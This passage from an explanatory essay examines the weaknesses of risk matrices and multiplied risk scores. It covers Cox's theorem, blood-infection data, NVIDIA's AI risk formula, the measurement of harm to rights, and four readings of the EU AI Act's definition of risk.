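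Choosing better ratings can reduce such errors but not remove them. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains why. On a graph of frequency against severity, hazards with the same product of the two lie on a curve, but the cells of a matrix have straight sides, so some equal risks will always end up in different cells.

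Cox asked what a matrix could still achieve, and proposed three conditions:

- Every hazard with the top rating is a greater risk than every hazard with the bottom rating.
- A small increase in frequency and severity never takes a hazard straight from the bottom rating to the top one.
- Equal risks get equal ratings as far as possible, at least at the top and bottom of the scale.

The health service's matrix fails the second condition. A hazard that happens slightly less than once a month and does harm just short of a serious injury gets a low rating. If it becomes slightly more frequent and slightly worse, its rating jumps to high.

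Cox proved that in a matrix with three rows and three columns, only one pattern of three ratings satisfies all the conditions. The left column and bottom row must be low, the top right cell high, and the other three cells medium. A hospital that adopted this pattern would have to rate every rare hazard low, including fatal ones, which few hospitals would be comfortable doing.

### How often the fault matters

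How well a matrix ranks hazards depends on how their frequency and severity are distributed. If hazards are spread evenly over Cox's two-by-two matrix, with frequency and severity unrelated, a medium-rated hazard has a larger product of the two than a low-rated one in about 83% of pairs. The matrix is then useful, though far from perfect. It does better if frequency and severity rise together.

A risk matrix can put hazards in the wrong order when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern in many, if not most, of the places where people use matrices, because organisations have already dealt with most hazards that are both frequent and severe. The matrix does not always fail under this pattern. For instance, if each hazard's frequency and severity added up to 1.2 instead of 0.75, the matrix would correctly order every pair of hazards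 with different ratings.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested for the problem using 12 infections that patients in Canada might have caught from donated blood. They took the frequency of each infection from public records, mostly for blood donors, and gave it a severity between 10 and 100,000. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, the kind of condition Cox had warned about. Yet the matrix did not put the real infections in the wrong order. The Epstein-Barr virus, whose frequency multiplied by severity was 90, got a medium rating, and none of the low-rated infections had a product above 3.

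However, the low category was very broad, with products from 0.003 to 3. Cox's error also appeared when the researchers filled a gap in the data with four artificial infections based on a fitted curve. Two of the four were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a virus with a risk of 10 on the same curve was rated low. The error can therefore occur with realistic figures, but a dozen infections are too few to show how common it is.

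Vatanpour and colleagues would keep the matrix as a way to start a discussion about what could go wrong, provided nobody treats its output as the decision. They say they have no better tool to offer when people know little about frequency or severity. But *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found, in two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total, that a matrix did not always inform people better than plain text.

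Defenders can also question Cox's use of frequency multiplied by severity to judge matrices. Kaplan and Garrick had already objected that this product treats a rare disaster and a frequent mishap as equal. If severe harm deserves extra weight, hazard A may be worse than hazard B. Squaring the severity would not reverse their order, but cubing it would. Even so, this weighting doesn't justify the matrix's ratings, because the matrix also gives a medium rating to a hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1, which would rank far below B if severity had extra weight.

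Krisper would replace matrices with estimated ranges, which a computer can combine by simulation into something like a risk curve. A nurse who puts a hazard in the "possible" row has already given such a range, between one and eleven times a year, which answers the possible objection that nobody has the numbers. The service could record that range and use it in a calculation, and still show managers the matrix as a quick overview. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a similar compromise for drinking water in Alberta, Canada, where assessors assign numbers first, then multiply them to decide where a hazard goes in the matrix.

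Even a perfect ranking would not show how to spend a budget, because a matrix leaves out what each remedy costs and how well it works. Suppose a high-rated hazard causes six injuries a year and a medium-rated one causes four. If halving the first would prevent three injuries a year for £600,000, and eliminating the second would prevent four for £20,000, the service should start with the second.

### Choosing the row and column

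Two careful people can put the same hazard in different cells of a risk matrix. When a patient on warfarin takes ibuprofen, the patient may be unharmed, have a stomach bleed or die. One assessor might reasonably choose the column for the worst outcome, and another the column for the most likely one.

Krisper finds similar ambiguities in the international standard for the safety of car electronics. One category of exposure covers situations that arise a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers those that arise once a month or more for an average driver. The standard does not specify whether "most" means 51% or 99%, or which category includes a situation that arises six times a year. The choice matters because, according to Krisper, moving a borderline case down one safety level can halve the cost of developing the product.

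The result also depends on how finely people divide the hazards. The chatbot's ten serious injuries a year count as one medium-rated hazard, "wrong advice about medicines". If the supplier lists 20 groups of medicines separately, each causes an average of one injury every two years, which is rare. The matrix then shows 20 low ratings and no medium one, although the same patients are injured. An international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, acknowledges that there is no way to tell how many low risks make a medium one.

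### What the numbers on a scale mean

To get a finer ranking, many organisations number the rows and columns and multiply the two numbers. A hazard with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 4 scores 12. But these numbers show only an order, so a hazard with a severity of 4 is worse than one with a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as severe.

Krisper uses the psychologist Stanley Stevens's classification of scales to explain what is wrong. An ordinal scale, such as school grades, shows only which of two things ranks higher. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, differences are also meaningful. Only a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, has a true zero, which makes it meaningful to say that one thing is twice another. Multiplying two quantities gives a meaningful result if both are on ratio scales, but not if they are only ranks.

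The practical problem is that the result depends on which numbers someone happened to choose. Suppose likelihood and severity each have five levels, from very low to very high. Hazard C has a very low likelihood and a very high severity, and hazard D has a low likelihood and a medium severity. Krisper lists several common ways to number five levels, and three of them give these scores:

| Numbers for the five levels | Hazard C | Hazard D | Greater risk |
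|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | D |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | D |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | C |

The rows use the same information about both hazards, but in the second row a hazard that could kill people is rated as having no risk.

Official guidance sometimes makes the same mistake. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, criticises an example matrix from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. The matrix's numbers imply that a "remote" event with "hazardous" consequences is exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" one with "major" consequences.

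Likelihood and severity scores can be combined arithmetically if each score stands for a real quantity. If each step up the likelihood scale means ten times as often, and each step up the severity scale means ten times as much harm, adding the two scores ranks hazards by expected harm. But the assessors then need evidence that the steps are that size, which requires the kind of estimate they had hoped to avoid.

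### A score from 1 to 64

NVIDIA, the company that makes most of the chips used to train AI, published a risk framework in 2025 that multiplies scores of this kind. Stelling and colleagues quote its formula in their evaluation of 12 companies' safety policies. The original is by Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, who define risk as likelihood × severity × observability, and then break this down further:

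Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Component | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 (very low probability) | 4 (high probability) |
| Duration | 0.5 (transient) | 2 (permanent) |
| Speed of onset | 0.5 (gradual) | 2 (instantaneous) |
| Detectability | 0.5 (easily detected) | 2 (latent fault) |
| Predictability | 0.5 (localised) | 2 (random) |

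The lowest total is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Severity here covers only how long a hazard lasts and how suddenly it starts, not how many people are hurt or how badly. Suppose one fault in the health service's software instantly and permanently deletes patients' choice of pharmacy. Another gradually raises the recommended doses over an afternoon, and several patients die. If both have a frequency of 3 and an observability of 2, the lost preferences score 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 and the fatal doses score 3 × 1 × 2 = 6. The framework rates the duration of the hazard rather than of its effects, so the dosing fault counts as temporary even though the deaths are permanent.

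The frequency scores are also hard to interpret. Going from a very low probability to a high one multiplies the score by four, although the real probability may have risen a thousandfold.

Failure mode and effects analysis, an older engineering method, also multiplies severity by a score for how easily people can detect a failure. Krisper criticises the method and asks whether a hazard is less severe because someone can detect it. Detection can reduce harm if somebody acts in time, as when a pharmacist notices a dangerous combination of medicines. But a hidden watermark that identifies AI-written disinformation, one of NVIDIA's examples, does not help a reader who has already believed it.

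Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that could spread disinformation. Its risk score falls from 49 to 5 after the company blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a watermark. Stelling and colleagues object that the framework does not explain how the company arrives at the component scores, or why a remaining risk of 5 is acceptable. No combination of the listed scores gives 49 under the formula; the nearest possible totals are 48 and 64. The error may be harmless, since the example is only a template.

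Simkin and colleagues defend the framework by saying that the exact size of a score offers little insight and that the purpose is to compare risks across models. Such comparisons would be useful, because engineers who reduce one kind of risk may increase another. But the scores are a poor basis for comparison, since a different choice of numbers could change the order. The components are more useful on their own, because they show which part of a risk each safeguard is supposed to affect.

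An earlier step in the same framework avoids the problem. It rates a product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and takes the highest of the three. A health chatbot that only writes text and answers through a simple interface would get a 3 for use, a 2 for capabilities and a 1 for autonomy, so it would be at level 3. Taking the highest rating requires no arithmetic, but it assumes that a 3 for use is as serious as a 3 for capabilities.

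### Deaths, money, privacy and votes

So far, severity has been a single number or category. Assigning one requires comparing harms as different as a death, a stolen medical record and a rigged election. We can count deaths and measure theft in euros, but no obvious unit covers all three harms.

Gasiola and colleagues describe several obstacles to measuring harm to people's rights. A patient whose records leak may suffer no visible injury, only fear of how somebody might use the records. The same loss can also matter more to one person than to another, as when a burglar takes a cheap ring that belonged to the owner's mother. A system used by millions may have effects that nobody can trace. When the European Commission assessed the likely impact of the AI Act, it said that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

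Courts do sometimes put a monetary value on violations of rights. An EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Using such awards as a general unit of severity would be risky. If another court awarded €400,000 for a death, a leak of a million patients' records, at €400 each, would count as equal to a thousand deaths. Courts set damages to compensate a particular person for a particular wrong, not to compare the severity of different harms.

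More often, courts weigh rights against each other without assigning them numbers. A judge may decide that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that many such decisions reveal an order of importance, which analysts could use along with a coarse scale of severity. Assessments of a system's effects on human rights similarly use levels such as low, medium, high and very high. The order can change between cases, though, because a right that outweighs another in one case may not do so when the intrusion is smaller.

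In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) also prefer ranking to measurement. They point out that people who maintain a public database of AI incidents often give the same incident different severity scores. Their method takes annotated reports of real incidents and uses only the order of the severity levels. It identifies political and physical harms as the most urgent. This avoids inventing a number for each harm, but it still involves an assumption about the distance between levels. On ranked data, their measure is equivalent to one based on average rank, which treats the step from the lowest level to the next as equal to the step up to the highest.

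The survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how hard it is to build a common scale. Its five levels covered ten kinds of harm, so each level treated different harms as equally severe. The top level began at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is $100,000 per death. Two levels lower, "substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, about $1 million per casualty. The scale therefore implied that a death in a catastrophe was equivalent to about a tenth of the financial loss that a casualty was in a smaller accident.

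The severity scale also had a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers had raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from the lower figure to the higher one because some risks already did more than $10 billion in damage, but they left the level below ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level. They acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts who rated political and physical risks on this scale may have given the same rating to harms they considered very different in severity.

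### Many small harms and one large one

Comparing a small harm to many people with a large harm to one is hard even within medicine. Suppose one chatbot leaves a million patients needlessly anxious for an evening, and another kills one patient. Under the National Health Service criteria that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted, the anxiety could fall at the lowest level, which covers injuries that need little or no treatment, or at the highest, which includes effects on "a large number of patients".

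Adding up the harm requires deciding how many anxious evenings are as bad as one death. If the number is 100,000, the first chatbot does ten times as much harm as the second, but if it is ten million, the second does ten times as much harm as the first.

Almost everyone accepts tiny risks of death for small benefits, for instance by driving to a shop for something they could do without. That probably includes people who would reject any exchange rate between anxious evenings and deaths because no number of evenings seems as bad as a death. If each of a million patients would accept a 1 in 10 million chance of dying to avoid one anxious evening, they are in effect treating ten million such evenings as equal to one death.

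This argument is strongest when the same people bear the risk and get the benefit. It is weaker if the chatbot spares healthy patients some worry but raises the risk for patients on warfarin, who never agreed to that trade. A single total of everyone's harm would not show that the benefit and the added risk go to different people. The service could report deaths, illnesses and other damage separately, as the Reactor Safety Study did, so that managers can see how much of one harm they are accepting to reduce another.

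### Four readings of "combination"

The AI Act calls risk a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm. People who agreed on both numbers could still rank risks differently, depending on how they read "combination". Gasiola and colleagues discuss four readings: expected harm, a balance of harms against benefits and the cost of regulation, priority to severity, and priority to probability.

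Suppose the health service is considering three AI systems and has scored all harms and benefits on a single points scale. A reminder service sometimes tells patients the wrong appointment time. A triage tool decides how soon patients see a doctor and may delay someone who is seriously ill. A dosing program could give an entire ward too much insulin.

| System | Probability of harm in a year | Severity of that harm | Benefit in a year |
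|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder service | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| Triage tool | 20% | 100 | 30 |
| Dosing program | 1% | 1,000 | 5 |

The expected harm is 9 points for the reminder service, 20 for the triage tool and 10 for the dosing program. Subtracting the benefits leaves 8, −10 and 5. The four readings then rank the systems as follows:

| Reading | Highest risk | Middle | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
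| Expected harm | Triage tool | Dosing program | Reminder service |
| Balancing against benefits | Reminder service | Dosing program | Triage tool |
| Severity first | Dosing program | Triage tool | Reminder service |
| Probability first | Reminder service | Triage tool | Dosing program |

Each reading puts the three systems in a different order, and the triage tool can be the most or the least risky. With a severity cut-off of 50 points, the reminder service would be excluded, so nobody would need to estimate how often it does harm. A regulator who considered probability first, with a cut-off of 10%, would never examine the dosing program, even though it could do the most damage.

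Balancing also includes what a rule would cost. Suppose an inspection costs the equivalent of 6 points and halves the expected harm of any system. It would prevent 10 points of expected harm from the triage tool, but only 4.5 from the reminder service and 5 from the dosing program. Only the triage tool is therefore worth inspecting, even though its benefits exceed its harms by the widest margin.

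Gasiola and colleagues think the Act combines balancing with putting severity first. They found that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines gave a method for calculating risk. The supplier of the triage tool could therefore argue for subtracting the tool's benefits from its risk, and a patients' group could argue against doing so.

The readings also need different information. The severity-first reading needs only a ranking of harms and a cut-off, so ordinal scales are enough. The expected-harm reading needs a severity scale on which 1,000 points is ten times as bad as 100. The balancing reading needs that scale and a way to measure benefits in the same unit, so someone has to decide how many shorter waits would make up for a missed heart attack.
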